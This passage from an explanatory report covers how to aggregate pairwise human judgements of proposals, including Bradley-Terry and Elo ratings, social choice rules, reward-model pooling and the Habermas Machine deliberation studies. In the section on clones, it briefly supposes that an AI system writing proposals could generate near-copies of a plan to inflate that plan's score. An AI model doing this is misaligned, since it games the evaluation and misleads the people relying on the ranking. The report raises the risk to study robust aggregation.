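Counting wins is often enough to rank the proposals. *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics* (Jones, 2025) reanalysed published studies and found that using win counts instead of a statistical model made the results less reliable or less valid in about a fifth of cases. The model matters most when some proposals have faced stronger opponents than others.

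### Three plans and sixty comparisons

Suppose the hospital adds a Plan C and collects 20 comparisons for each pair. Plan A beats Plan B 14 to 6, and Plan B beats Plan C 12 to 8. Before counting the votes on A and C, the hospital can work out what the Bradley-Terry model predicts. The odds of A against B are 14/6, or 2.33, and the odds of B against C are 12/8, or 1.5. In this model, odds multiply along a chain:

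π_A / π_C = (14/6) × (12/8) = 3.5.

The chance that A beats C is 3.5 / (3.5 + 1), or 77.8 percent, which is between 15 and 16 wins out of 20. The panel then prefers A to C by 15 to 5, or 75 percent.

This result is weak evidence for the model because the prediction was very uncertain. The prediction is based on 40 comparisons, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 49 to 93 percent (own calculation), so almost any win for A would have been consistent with it.

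Using all 60 comparisons, the best estimates are λ_C = 0, λ_B = 0.36 and λ_A = 1.16 (own calculation):

| Pair | Actual result | Result predicted from the strengths |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 14 to 6 | 13.8 to 6.2 |
| B against C | 12 to 8 | 11.8 to 8.2 |
| A against C | 15 to 5 | 15.2 to 4.8 |

The predicted results differ slightly from the actual ones because two differences in strength have to account for three results. Each plan's predicted total of wins still matches its actual total, as the condition requires. Plan A, for instance, won 29 times, and its predicted wins of 13.8 and 15.2 add up to 29.

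### Elo ratings and the order of the votes

Many public rankings of AI systems have used Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo developed for chess. All competitors start with the same rating, often 1500. The expected chance that A beats B is 1 / (1 + 10^((s_B − s_A)/400)), where s_A and s_B are the current ratings. This is the Bradley-Terry curve in different units, with a lead of 400 points corresponding to odds of ten to one. After each comparison, A's new rating is

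s_A + K × (result − expected chance),

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K, often 32, sets the size of the steps. B loses whatever A gains.

Each Elo update depends on the current ratings, so the same votes in a different order give different ratings. With K at 32, Plan A's 14 to 6 result against Plan B puts it 223 points ahead if its six losses come first, but only 5 points ahead if its 14 wins come first. The Bradley-Terry estimate is 147 points either way (own calculations). The order is only noise for fixed proposals, because their text doesn't change between votes, whereas a chess player may be improving, so it makes sense to give recent games more weight. Analysts can avoid this noise by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes at once, or reduce it by averaging Elo ratings over many random orders.

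### Ten teaching systems and 246 comparisons

The Teaching Monster challenge, a contest for AI systems that make lesson videos, shows how much can be learned from a realistic number of votes (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *Findings of the First Teaching Monster Challenge*). An AI judge scored videos from 77 teams, and the ten highest-scoring systems went on to human judging. In May 2026, 59 people from an online platform watched pairs of videos on the same topic and chose the one that would better help a described learner, such as an eighth-grader who is new to statistical models. They had to play both videos to the end and write down a reason for their choice. They made 246 comparisons, covering 43 of the 45 possible pairs of systems.

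That is about five comparisons per pair, too few to tell reliably which system is better. If two systems are equally good, one of them will still win by 4 to 1 or better 37.5 percent of the time, and by 5 to 0 about 6 percent of the time (own calculations).

A rating draws on more than that, because each system took part in about 49 comparisons against various opponents. Lin and colleagues used Elo ratings and estimated the uncertainty by drawing 1,000 random samples from the collected votes, with some votes repeated and others left out, and recalculating the ratings each time. These were the results at the places that mattered most:

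| Place | System | Rating | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tsunumon | 1670 | 1588 to 1742 |
| 2 | ScaffoldAI | 1570 | 1459 to 1669 |
| 3 | OmegaZeroRe | 1567 | 1472 to 1660 |
| 4 | babyshark | 1505 | 1419 to 1592 |
| 10 | Kuro | 1380 | 1269 to 1499 |

Three systems could go on to the final. The interval of the third-placed system overlapped with those of all seven systems below it, so the organisers used tie-breakers they had fixed in advance. OmegaZeroRe and babyshark had each won four of their eight direct comparisons. OmegaZeroRe was rated 62 points higher, but the overlapping intervals left that difference in doubt. It also had a better record against one common opponent, winning 12 of 20 comparisons while babyshark won 2 of 8. A 62-point lead means winning about 59 percent of the time. An 80 percent chance of confirming such a lead by direct comparison would require about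 250 votes on that one pair (own calculation), as many as the challenge collected for all ten systems.

The intervals are probably also too narrow, because the resampling treated every vote as independent. Each session compared one pair of systems on four topics, and four votes from one person carry less information than votes from four people. The 246 comparisons came from about 62 sessions, or between one and two per pair, so a single person often decided how two systems compared.

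In the final, a panel of teachers, school principals and professors also ranked tsunumon first, but reversed the order of the other two finalists. The AI judge's earlier scores did not help rank the ten best systems. All ten scores were near the top of its scale, and the resulting order had a correlation of −0.17 with the human one.

### Choosing which pairs to show

The hospital learns little from comparing an excellent plan with a hopeless one, because the winner is obvious in advance. The information in a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that one side wins, and is greatest when p is one half. Adaptive methods therefore use the early votes to pair proposals of similar strength. In the Teaching Monster challenge, the organisers first compared broadly and later concentrated on systems close to third place, because the decision was between those systems.

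In education, adaptive pairing led to claims that researchers later had to revise. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, had 23 teachers and examiners compare 564 geography essays and reported a reliability of 0.97 out of a possible 1. The usual coefficient is

reliability = (variance of the estimated strengths − average squared error) / variance of the estimated strengths.

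Scale separation reliability rises when the strengths are far apart compared with their margins of error. But *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) showed in simulations that adaptive pairing could produce values above 0.8 from purely random choices.

For example, if eight essays are compared over three rounds, with a coin toss deciding each comparison and winners paired with winners, one essay will win all three times. Its last win is against an essay that had already won twice, so the model estimates its strength as very high. Because it is never compared with the essays at the bottom, no later result corrects the estimate. The estimated strengths spread out, and the coefficient is calculated as if that spread reflected real differences between the essays.

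Real judges' comparisons of the 150 English essays confirmed the problem. Benton and Gallacher report a reliability of 0.97 with adaptive pairs and 0.72 with random pairs, yet the strengths from the random pairs predicted the pupils' other results slightly better. According to Hamilton and Tawn, one company that sells comparative judgement software made its pairing less adaptive, and the largest platform, No More Marking, stopped developing its own adaptive method. Hamilton and Tawn think these changes go too far, because adaptive pairing gets more information from each vote. In their simulations with 100 items and 20 comparisons per item, four common corrections all worked well with random pairs, but only one worked with adaptive pairs. That correction treats every item as having won and lost a small fraction of a comparison against every other item. A further correction based on repeated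 simulation removed most of the remaining distortion.

Advice on how many comparisons to collect has also changed. *On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment* (2022) recommended 41 per item, based on simulations. In *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) analysed 101 real datasets and concluded that ten are generally enough. They also advise aiming for a coefficient of 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7.

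The Teaching Monster challenge collected 49 comparisons per system, more than both numbers, but third place was still uncertain. The same formula gives a reliability of only about 0.5 (own calculation from the ratings and intervals). The ten systems were the best of 77 and differed much less than a typical set of school essays, and it takes many votes to separate systems that are nearly equal. A hospital that asks an AI system for forty plans and shows the panel only the best few will have the same problem. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) suggests measuring uncertainty about the ranks themselves. For the hospital, that could mean reporting the probability that a plan belongs in the top three.

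Even an accurate reliability coefficient measures agreement among judges. *Scale Separation Reliability*, a study of what the coefficient means, supported interpreting it as a correlation between different groups of judges, but found mixed evidence for interpreting it as a correlation with the truth.

### Ties, position and length

Judges often see no difference between two proposals. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) had two language researchers rank AI-written research proposals and allowed ties. The two gave the same answer on 44 percent of the resulting pairs. On another 46 percent, one saw a tie and the other had a preference. They preferred opposite proposals on only about 10 percent. If the study had forced a choice, the researchers would have broken many of the ties at random, and this would have looked like real disagreement.

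The simplest way to handle a tie is to count it as half a win for each side. In 1970, the statistician Roger Davidson proposed giving ties their own probability. His version adds the term ν√(π_A π_B) to the two strengths in the denominator, and the probability of a tie is that term divided by the total. Ties are most likely between equally strong plans, and ν, which is estimated from the votes, measures how readily judges declare a tie. Neither method distinguishes "these plans are equally good" from "I can't tell", so judges should be offered both answers when they cannot check the plans.

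Some judges favour whichever proposal they see first or on the left. *Howzat?* (2024), a study of hints for beginning programmers, checked how often each judge picked the hint on the left, since a judge who always does so is probably not reading. Careful judges may also be affected when the texts are long. Kelly and colleagues report a concern that a judge who has to remember the first text while reading the second may fall back on a private standard, which comparison is meant to prevent.

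Swapping the sides at random prevents position bias from favouring any one proposal. Ma and colleagues showed their AI judges every pair in both orders. An analyst can also add a constant δ to the strength of whichever proposal is on the left. If the left proposal wins 55 percent of the time when the two are equally strong, δ is 0.2.

Length is harder to deal with, because a plan may be longer for good reasons. An analyst could add a similar term for the difference in length, but this would also remove credit for an extra page on what to do when a nurse is off sick. In the essay study, examiners who compared essays were no more likely to favour long ones than examiners who marked them. Very short essays did badly under both methods, and very long ones did no better than those of average length. Those examiners knew what the exam was meant to reward, whereas the users in Search Arena, who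 tended to prefer longer answers, had no such guide.

### Cycles

A panel may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent such a cycle, because it places all proposals on a single scale. If C had beaten A by 12 to 8 in the hospital's vote, the model would have put A first with 22 wins, C second with 20 and B last with 18. Someone reading that ranking could not tell that the panel preferred C to A.

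Many cycles arise by chance. A judge who flips a coin for each of three pairs produces a cycle one time in four. Ten proposals contain 120 groups of three, so a judge who guessed on every pair would produce about 30 cycles. In the hospital's example, a 12 to 8 win for C would be just enough to count as statistically significant evidence against the model, but an 11 to 9 win would not (own calculations).

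Real cycles can arise when judges decide different pairs on different qualities. A might beat B on safety, B might beat C on cost, and C might beat A because nurses find it easier. Cycles can also arise when the judges want different things, and a single scale then hides their conflict, which the next section discusses. Organisers should therefore compare the model's predictions with the actual result for each pair before they publish a ranking.

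### When some judges are more reliable than others

The models so far treat every vote alike. In comparative judgement, researchers often measure how badly each judge's choices fit the overall ranking and remove the worst. Crowd-BT, which Xi Chen and colleagues introduced in 2013, estimates each judge's reliability together with the strengths. Judge k has a reliability η_k between 0 and 1, and the chance that this judge prefers A to B is

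η_k × p_AB + (1 − η_k) × (1 − p_AB),

where p_AB is the Bradley-Terry chance. A judge with η = 1 follows the Bradley-Terry model, a judge with η = 0.5 is guessing, and one with η = 0 tends to pick the weaker proposal. The method works well against careless workers, whose votes it learns to ignore.

However, the votes alone don't determine which judges are right. Reversing the ranking and replacing every judge's η with 1 − η leaves the probability of the votes unchanged, so the data can't distinguish six good judges and three perverse ones from the reverse. Analysts therefore have to add an assumption, usually that most judges are better than chance.

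On the hospital's panel, that assumption could produce a badly wrong ranking. Suppose the plans differ a lot in quality and the ones with more citations are worse. Six judges pick the plan with more citations 80 percent of the time, and three who know about infection control do so only 10 percent of the time. Crowd-BT will then give the six a reliability of about 0.8 and the three informed judges about 0.1. A reliability of 0.1 turns each informed judge's vote into evidence for the opposite plan, with odds of nine to one. If two of the six join the three informed judges on some pair, a plain majority picks the better plan by 5 to 4, but Crowd-BT puts the odds at more than 11,000 to 1 in favour of the worse plan (own calculation: 4⁴ / 4² × 9³).

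An ordinary majority vote is also affected by shared errors, but it doesn't reverse the dissenters' votes. The hospital can protect itself by estimating each judge's reliability from test questions with known answers, as long as judges who are good at those are also good at the real questions.

### Whether the best proposal is good enough

Since votes determine only differences in strength, forty useless plans can produce the same ratings as forty excellent ones. Plan A won 29 out of 40 comparisons, so the panel liked it better than B and C, but may still not want it on the ward.

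The hospital can partly address this by entering its present routine as one more proposal. Lin and colleagues did something similar when they had people compare videos from three of the systems with videos from three sources outside the contest, including an automatic search that returned an existing video for each topic. The existing videos beat the fifth-placed system in eight of nine comparisons and the second-placed one in six of nine, and lost to the winner in six of nine. Nine comparisons are few, but nothing in the contest ranking indicated that the second-placed system might be worse than searching for a video online.

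A comparison with the present routine is still relative, because that routine may be bad too. To enforce a minimum standard, someone has to judge each proposal on its own. The AI judge in the Teaching Monster challenge found a critical factual error in about one in six submitted videos, and a viewer comparing two lessons can prefer one without noticing that it teaches something false. The hospital would have to check separately whether Plan A meets its safety and staffing requirements, and be prepared to reject all forty plans.

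## Which proposal wins when the judges want different things?

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that all the judges are looking for the same quality and sometimes misjudge it. But the hospital's nine judges may also disagree because one cares most about infections, another about the nurses' workload and another about patients' dignity. The aggregation rule then determines how much each judge's preferences count, and two reasonable rules can lead to different winning plans from the same votes.

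### Mistakes and different aims

A vote of 5 to 4 for Plan A may come from nine judges who all want fewer infections and are unsure which plan would achieve that, or from five who firmly prefer A and four who firmly prefer B.

Averaging suits only the first case. If the judges' mistakes are independent, they partly cancel out, so a vote with more judges shows more clearly which plan is better. In the second case, 900 people might split 500 to 400. The hospital would know more precisely how many people hold each view, but the average would not get closer to a right answer, because there isn't one. A halfway compromise, such as isolating every second carrier, may be something nobody wants.

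In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Ge, Halpern and colleagues apply this distinction to training AI systems. They write that fitting a Bradley-Terry model belongs to a tradition that treats votes as noisy estimates of one truth, but people who judge AI outputs can legitimately differ in their values or priorities.

Asking the judges again can help separate the two cases. If each judge picked A with a chance of 5/9 every time, a judge would give the same answer twice only about 51 percent of the time (own calculation: (5/9)² + (4/9)²). Judges with firm preferences would nearly always repeat their answer. But a judge who wrongly believes that washing spreads MRSA would also repeat theirs, so consistency alone doesn't prove a difference in aims. The hospital could show the judges the results of the intensive care trial and ask once more. Judges who switch were probably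 disagreeing about a fact, and many of those who don't switch probably have different aims.

### Nine judges and three rules

Suppose the third option, Plan C, is now Plan B with a cheaper antiseptic that irritates the skin. All nine judges prefer B to C, but they disagree about A. Five rank A first because they want most patients left alone, and the other four rank it last because they can't accept isolation.

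In head-to-head comparisons, Plan A beats both Plan B and Plan C by 5 to 4. This makes Plan A the Condorcet winner, which is a proposal that wins a majority against every other proposal.

His contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda proposed giving each plan points according to its rank. With three plans, each judge gives two points to their first choice, one to the second and none to the last. Plan A gets 5 × 2 = 10 points, Plan B gets 5 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 13, and Plan C gets 4, so B wins.

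A Bradley-Terry fit also picks B if the hospital pools all the comparisons and each judge has compared every pair once:

| Rule | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majorities won against other plans | 2 | 1 | 0 | A |
| Borda points | 10 | 13 | 4 | B |
| Bradley-Terry strength λ, with C at 0 | 1.02 | 1.52 | 0 | B |

The strengths were calculated for this report. They imply that B should beat A 62 percent of the time, although only four of the nine judges (44 percent) prefer B to A. This happens because the fit matches each plan's total wins, and B has 13 out of 18 while A has 10. These totals are also the plans' Borda points, since a judge's ranking gives a plan one point for every plan below it. Fitting strengths and counting Borda points therefore always produce the same order when every pair is compared equally often.

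There is a case for both Plan A and Plan B. More than half of the judges prefer A to either alternative, but four rank it last, and nobody ranks B last. The Borda count treats the two-place gap between B and A in those four rankings as a sign that the four judges care more than the other five. They may, if the thought of isolation horrifies them, but the only evidence is that they ranked Plan C between B and A, which they could do only because someone had put C on the list.

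Without Plan C, A beats B by 5 to 4 under all three rules. So adding C, which all nine judges consider worse than B, made B win. This matters when an AI system writes the proposals, because it can easily produce many slightly worse versions of one plan to raise that plan's score. A rule is independent of clones if adding near-copies of a proposal can't change the result this way. According to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), researchers showed in 2025 that reweighting the comparisons can make a Bradley-Terry fit robust to clones.

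### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

Majority cycles can arise even when every judge is consistent. If three judges rank plans A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 2 to 1. If the hospital votes on two plans first and then votes between the winner and the third, the third plan always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the plan.

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters. Social choice theory is the study of rules for combining the preferences of many people. Four voters rank ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. A majority of 12 prefers A to B, 13 prefer B to C, and 15 prefer C to A. Three well-known rules then choose three different winners:

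| Rule | How it works | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Points for places | C, B, A |
| Instant runoff | Drops the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes | A, B, C |
| Ranked pairs | Gives up the narrowest majority in the cycle | B, C, A |

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings can avoid every such difficulty. He required the rule to produce a complete order without cycles, whatever the judges' rankings are. The rule must put A above B if every judge prefers A to B, and its order of A and B must depend only on how the judges order those two, whatever they think of C. With three or more options, only a dictatorship, in which one judge's preferences always prevail, meets all these conditions.

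The Borda count fails the last condition, as Plan C showed. Majority comparison meets it but can end in a cycle. Conitzer and colleagues draw the usual lesson that a rule for combining rankings must let third options matter to some degree. Some rules are still better than others, and not every panel will run into trouble. If all judges place the plans on the same scale from least to most washing, and each likes a plan less the further it is from their favourite, an odd number of judges can't produce a majority cycle.

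Arrow's theorem concerns rankings, so the hospital might avoid it by asking judges for scores that show how strongly they prefer each proposal. But *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a later essay from the team behind the Habermas Machine described below, calls it questionable to compare the strength of different people's preferences directly, and warns that scores may reward exaggeration.

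### What a reward model learns from people who differ

Companies that train language models on human comparisons usually pool the answers of many people and fit one reward model to them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyzes the effects of this pooling. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the judge's identity or the standard the judge was told to apply.

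A proposal's Borda count is the average chance that people prefer it to another proposal. A Bradley-Terry fit provably orders the proposals exactly as the Borda count does, whatever the hidden context. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a model that can give any proposal any score.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises American school pupils on college admissions. Developers ask users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from low-income families. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. If 80 percent of users are rich and gain one point from the change, while the other 20 percent lose ten, the average user is 1.2 points worse off (own figures: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10), although four out of five preferred the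 change. They show that a model fitted by least squares to people's actual benefits would learn the average benefit. But comparisons don't record how much each person benefits, and asking people for that brings back the problem of a common scale.

Because of the link to the Borda count, people also have a reason to misreport their preferences. In the hospital's vote, the five supporters of Plan A could pretend to prefer C to B. Plan A would then win with 10 points, against 9 for C and 8 for B. C would lose by only one point, even though all nine voters think it is worse than B.

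As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues estimate a distribution of scores for each answer. They tested this on comparisons in which some people had chosen the more helpful of two answers and others the less harmful one. The method detected the answers on which these two aims conflicted. A hospital could do something similar by publishing how the judges split on each plan next to its average score.

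### When all the judges agree and the model does not

Ge and colleagues show that a reward model can override a unanimous preference, which a Borda count never does. This can happen because the model has to score texts that no judge has compared, and it does so from features of the text. In their model the score is linear, meaning it is a weighted sum of those features.

Ge and colleagues test such models against two conditions, or axioms. Pareto optimality requires that if every judge prefers one proposal to another, the result must rank it higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority preferences form a ranking without cycles, and some set of weights can produce that ranking, the rule must return it. They prove that linear Bradley-Terry fitting fails both, as does every other method in a broad family that penalises a model for contradicting the judges' choices.

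A small example shows how this can happen (own example, in the spirit of their proof). Five judges want as much washing as possible and four want as little as possible. All nine also care slightly about informing patients. They compare four plans:

| Plan | Washes a week | Information for patients |
|---|---|---|
| W | 3 | A full leaflet |
| X | 1 | None |
| Y | 0 | A one-line notice |
| Z | 0 | None |

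Both W and X beat Z by 5 to 4. But if washing has a positive weight, W's three washes should win by more than X's one. W's only other feature is its leaflet, so the software can make the margins equal only by giving information a negative weight. The model then ranks Y below Z, although all nine judges prefer the notice to nothing. This happens only if the notice is a very small improvement, because with a larger one the unanimous vote for Y would outweigh the poor fit elsewhere.

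The proof shows that such errors must occur for some sets of votes, but not how often they occur in practice. Commercial reward models are large neural networks, which are not linear overall, although Ge and colleagues note that the last step is linear once the part that turns text into features is fixed. Ge and colleagues also offer a more complicated rule that satisfies both axioms. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes a practical algorithm that violated both axioms less often than linear Bradley-Terry fitting did on artificial and real preference data.

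### One label for many experts

Experts who score business ideas disagree too. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) reports about 3,000 expert scores of 300 product ideas based on patents. The experts used six criteria, including technical validity, innovativeness and market size. They often disagreed on exact scores but agreed more when the task was only to separate the better ideas from the rest. Hirota and colleagues take this as a sign that the differences between experts are systematic rather than random.

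They then compared three kinds of AI judge. One had only the scoring instructions, one also had past scores from a mixture of experts, and one had past scores from the expert it was supposed to match. On all six criteria, the judge fitted to one expert matched that expert better than the judge fitted to the mixture did.

Differences in harshness could also explain the result, so it doesn't show that the experts had different aims. An expert who marks harshly would be easier to match from their own past scores, and harshness would fit the finding that experts agreed better on rough selection. A good match also doesn't mean that the expert was right about the ideas. Each idea received about ten scores spread over six criteria, an average of fewer than two per criterion, so the pooled scores rested on very few people.

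Still, the study gives reason not to treat "the human score" as a single thing that an AI judge should reproduce. If five experts give an idea 2 points and four give it 5, the average is 3.3. An AI judge that gives 3.3 matches the average but differs from every expert by more than a point. In pairwise data, the label "humans preferred A" is the same after a vote of 5 to 4 as after 9 to 0. Organisers who keep the individual answers can check how divided the judges were and change the aggregation rule later.

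The choice of judges also matters. Conitzer and colleagues note that developers have mostly recruited judges through online work platforms, and suggest either choosing a representative sample of the people the system will affect, as citizens' assemblies do, or letting those people elect the judges.

### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, describes the largest experiment in which people ranked AI-written proposals about questions of value. The researchers built a system that writes a statement on behalf of a divided group. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. In all, 5,734 people in the United Kingdom took part in training and testing it.

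Groups of about five people considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, without ever talking to one another. Each person spent five minutes writing an opinion in private, and the system turned the opinions into several group statements, which the members rated and ranked. They then wrote criticisms of the winning statement, the system revised it, and they ranked the new versions. Each question took about 15 minutes.

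Before the group sees any statements, a language model writes 16 candidates. A second, smaller model predicts how each member would rank them, based on that member's written opinion, and a voting rule picks a winner from these predicted rankings. According to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), the group then ranks four statements that have won such simulated elections, and the same rule combines the members' real rankings.

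That rule is the Schulze method. It picks the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise also counts indirect victories, which are as strong as the weakest victory in the chain. Among the 23 voters above, B beats C with 13 votes and C beats A with 15, so B has an indirect victory over A of strength 13. A's direct victory over B has only 12 votes, so B wins. Tessler and colleagues chose a rule that is independent of clones so that very similar candidates would not split the vote.

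They also used a Bradley-Terry model, but only to predict how much an individual member would agree with a statement, and they used the voting rule to handle differences between members. This avoids the pooling that Siththaranjan and colleagues analysed, though the simulated election is only as fair as the predictions. If the model's predictions are wrong for people who express themselves less clearly, their simulated votes will be wrong too.

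#### Results

To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators were ordinary participants rather than professionals, with some training and the promise of a generous bonus for each statement the group preferred. Group members preferred the AI's statement 56 percent of the time and the human's 44 percent. The AI's statements were longer (126 words against 105 on average), but they still received higher endorsement when the analysis controlled for length. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but there was no significant difference in their ratings of whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view.

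Members' criticism improved the statements. In three rounds of tests, members preferred the revised version 64 to 68 percent of the time. People might prefer a version because it comes later and they have put some effort into it, so another 50 groups compared statements that used their criticisms with statements that ignored them. These groups also ranked the statements that used their criticisms higher.

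People's views also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on either side of a question, which is 20 points for a group split 3 to 2 and 100 for a unanimous one. The gap grew by about eight points on average. In the first of the three tests, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. In groups that only read and rated one another's opinions, the gap did not change. But the AI may not have caused the shift, since views converged similarly in the rounds that a human mediator won.

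Minority opinions kept their influence on the statements. Tessler and colleagues used a language model to place opinions and statements on a line from one side of the question to the other. On average, 29 percent of a group was in the minority, and minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Still, people's own views moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

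A final test with a representative sample of 200 people from the UK produced similar results. All groups discussed the same nine questions, and their opinions shifted in the same direction on five. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 percent, for example, while views on Brexit did not change. Unlike in a normal citizens' assembly, no experts gave evidence, and the system doesn't check facts. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions can lead to an ill-informed statement. A winning statement is therefore evidence of what the group can accept, whether or not its claims are true.

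#### Criticism and later work

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted discussion to aim at consensus, and that optimising for it may undermine people's freedom to reason for themselves. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández examines the norms the designers built into the system, such as what counts as good deliberation and what part is left to the participants. Tessler and colleagues respond to the worry about consensus by arguing that people may endorse a statement because it fairly describes their remaining disagreement.

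Another worry, which the team itself raises in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), is that the safest way to win approval is to say little. The team's method produced informative statements in groups of five, but it might produce short, bland ones in a group of thousands. The essay suggests dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and then combining the statements in two further rounds. People could then check the result at every level, but nobody has yet shown that this approach works.

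*Habermolt* (2026) goes further in saving people's time by giving each participant an AI representative that deliberates for them. Its developers, writing in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, compare their process to a popularity contest that can favour unobjectionable but useless statements.

Larger groups also put minority views at risk. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had several language models summarise 300 opinions on each of ten topics. Every model represented unusual opinions less well than the rest. The gap was 34 times the gap for randomly picked opinions, but small in absolute terms (0.036 on the study's scale). The models wrote these summaries without a simulated election, so the result doesn't contradict the minority weights that Tessler and colleagues found. However, those weights come from groups of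 five and may not hold for 300 people.

It is also unclear how much the simulated election contributes. In its essay, the team credits the election with most of the system's success at winning endorsement. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) imitated the procedure with a smaller model and found no clear improvement when it chose from 50 candidate statements instead of one. Tessler and colleagues' evidence is stronger on this point because they asked real people, whereas the 2025 study used an automatic measure of how well a statement fits the least satisfied member.

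*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) is the closest later experiment with people. In this Google DeepMind study of 879 participants, groups of three divided real money among charities in a live text chat. AI facilitators did not significantly improve agreement. The groups' average consensus score rose from 52 to 81 without a facilitator, and from 51 to 78 with one of the AI strategies. The task was different and nobody voted on statements, so this isn't a replication of the 2024 study. But it points to a gap in that study, which compared the Habermas Machine with human mediators and with silent reading, but not with people simply talking to one another.

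Some people may not want to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a survey in which 1,850 Germans were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. The respondents had not seen what such a system produces.

### Choosing several statements instead of one

When judges disagree, a single statement may disappoint one side. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish et al., 2023) introduced an approach that instead produces a small set of statements representing the group's views in proportion to how many people hold them. Fish and colleagues collected written opinions from 100 people and condensed them into five statements.

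Choosing the five most popular statements would not represent people proportionally. If 60 people hold one view and 40 hold another, all five could express the view of the 60. Fish and colleagues use a condition called justified representation to prevent this. With n people and k statements, any group of at least n/k people who all approve of the same statement must include someone who approves of a statement in the final set. With 100 people and five statements, this applies to groups of 20 or more. The condition is weak because only one member of each group needs to be satisfied, but stronger versions exist.

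The condition has to hold for every statement anyone could write, not just for a fixed list of candidates as in an ordinary election. The method therefore needs a language model to predict how much a person would agree with a new statement, based on what that person wrote, and to write a statement that a given number of people would support strongly. The procedure finds a statement for one fifth of the participants, sets those people aside, and repeats this with the rest until it has five statements.

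The hard part is finding people with similar opinions. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), which describes a later system called PROSE, reports that GPT-4o did this poorly. PROSE therefore uses other software to group participants by the similarity of their texts, and GPT-4o then writes a statement for each group. PROSE also relies on GPT-4o to predict what participants would approve of. The mathematical guarantee thus applies to predicted approval, and organisers have to ask the participants themselves whether the statements represent them.

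Such a set would show the hospital that some of the people affected refuse isolation and others refuse washing by strangers, which a 5 to 4 vote hides. The hospital would still have to decide what to do. It could use different plans in different wards, let patients decline the washing, or look for a plan that both groups approve of, which is the idea behind bridging.

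## When do more judges make the verdict more accurate?

Suppose the nine judges all want fewer infections and disagree only about which plan will achieve that. The question then has a right answer. Whether 25 judges would find it more often than nine depends on how often each judge is right and how often the judges are wrong together.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the basic result, his jury theorem, in 1785. It concerns a majority vote between two options, one of which is correct whatever the judges think, so it applies to facts and forecasts but not to what nurses can accept. The theorem assumes that the number of judges is odd, to prevent ties, and that every judge has the same chance, above one half, of voting for the correct option. It also assumes that the judges are independent, meaning that one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more or less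 likely. Under these conditions, a larger panel is right more often than a smaller one, and its accuracy approaches 100 percent as it grows.

To see why it holds, add two judges to a panel of 2m + 1. They rescue a wrong verdict if exactly m of the old judges were right and both newcomers are right. They spoil a right verdict if exactly m + 1 were right and both newcomers are wrong. The difference between the two probabilities is

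C × (p(1 − p))^(m+1) × (2p − 1),

where C is the number of ways to pick m judges out of 2m + 1. Only the last factor can be negative, so two more judges help when p is above one half and do harm when it is below. With three judges who are each right 60 percent of the time, the gain is 3 × 0.24² × 0.2, or about 3.5 percentage points.

| Judges | Majority is right if each judge is right 60% of the time | Majority is right if each judge is right 45% of the time |
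|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 5 | 68% | 41% |
| 9 | 73% | 38% |
| 25 | 85% | 31% |
| 101 | 98% | 16% |

The condition that all judges are equally good also matters. If a hospital has a specialist who is right 80 percent of the time and adds two laypeople who are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right only 74 percent of the time. If the laypeople were each right 70 percent of the time, the majority would be right 83 percent of the time (own calculations). The best rule for independent judges weights each vote by ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the judge's probability of being right. The specialist's vote then gets a weight of 1.39 and each 60 percent layperson's vote gets 0.41, so the specialist would always outweigh the two laypeople combined. But the hospital needs to know how accurate each judge is before it can weight the votes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's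 *Jury Theorems* (2021) notes that any stand-in for competence, such as a university degree, may mislead.

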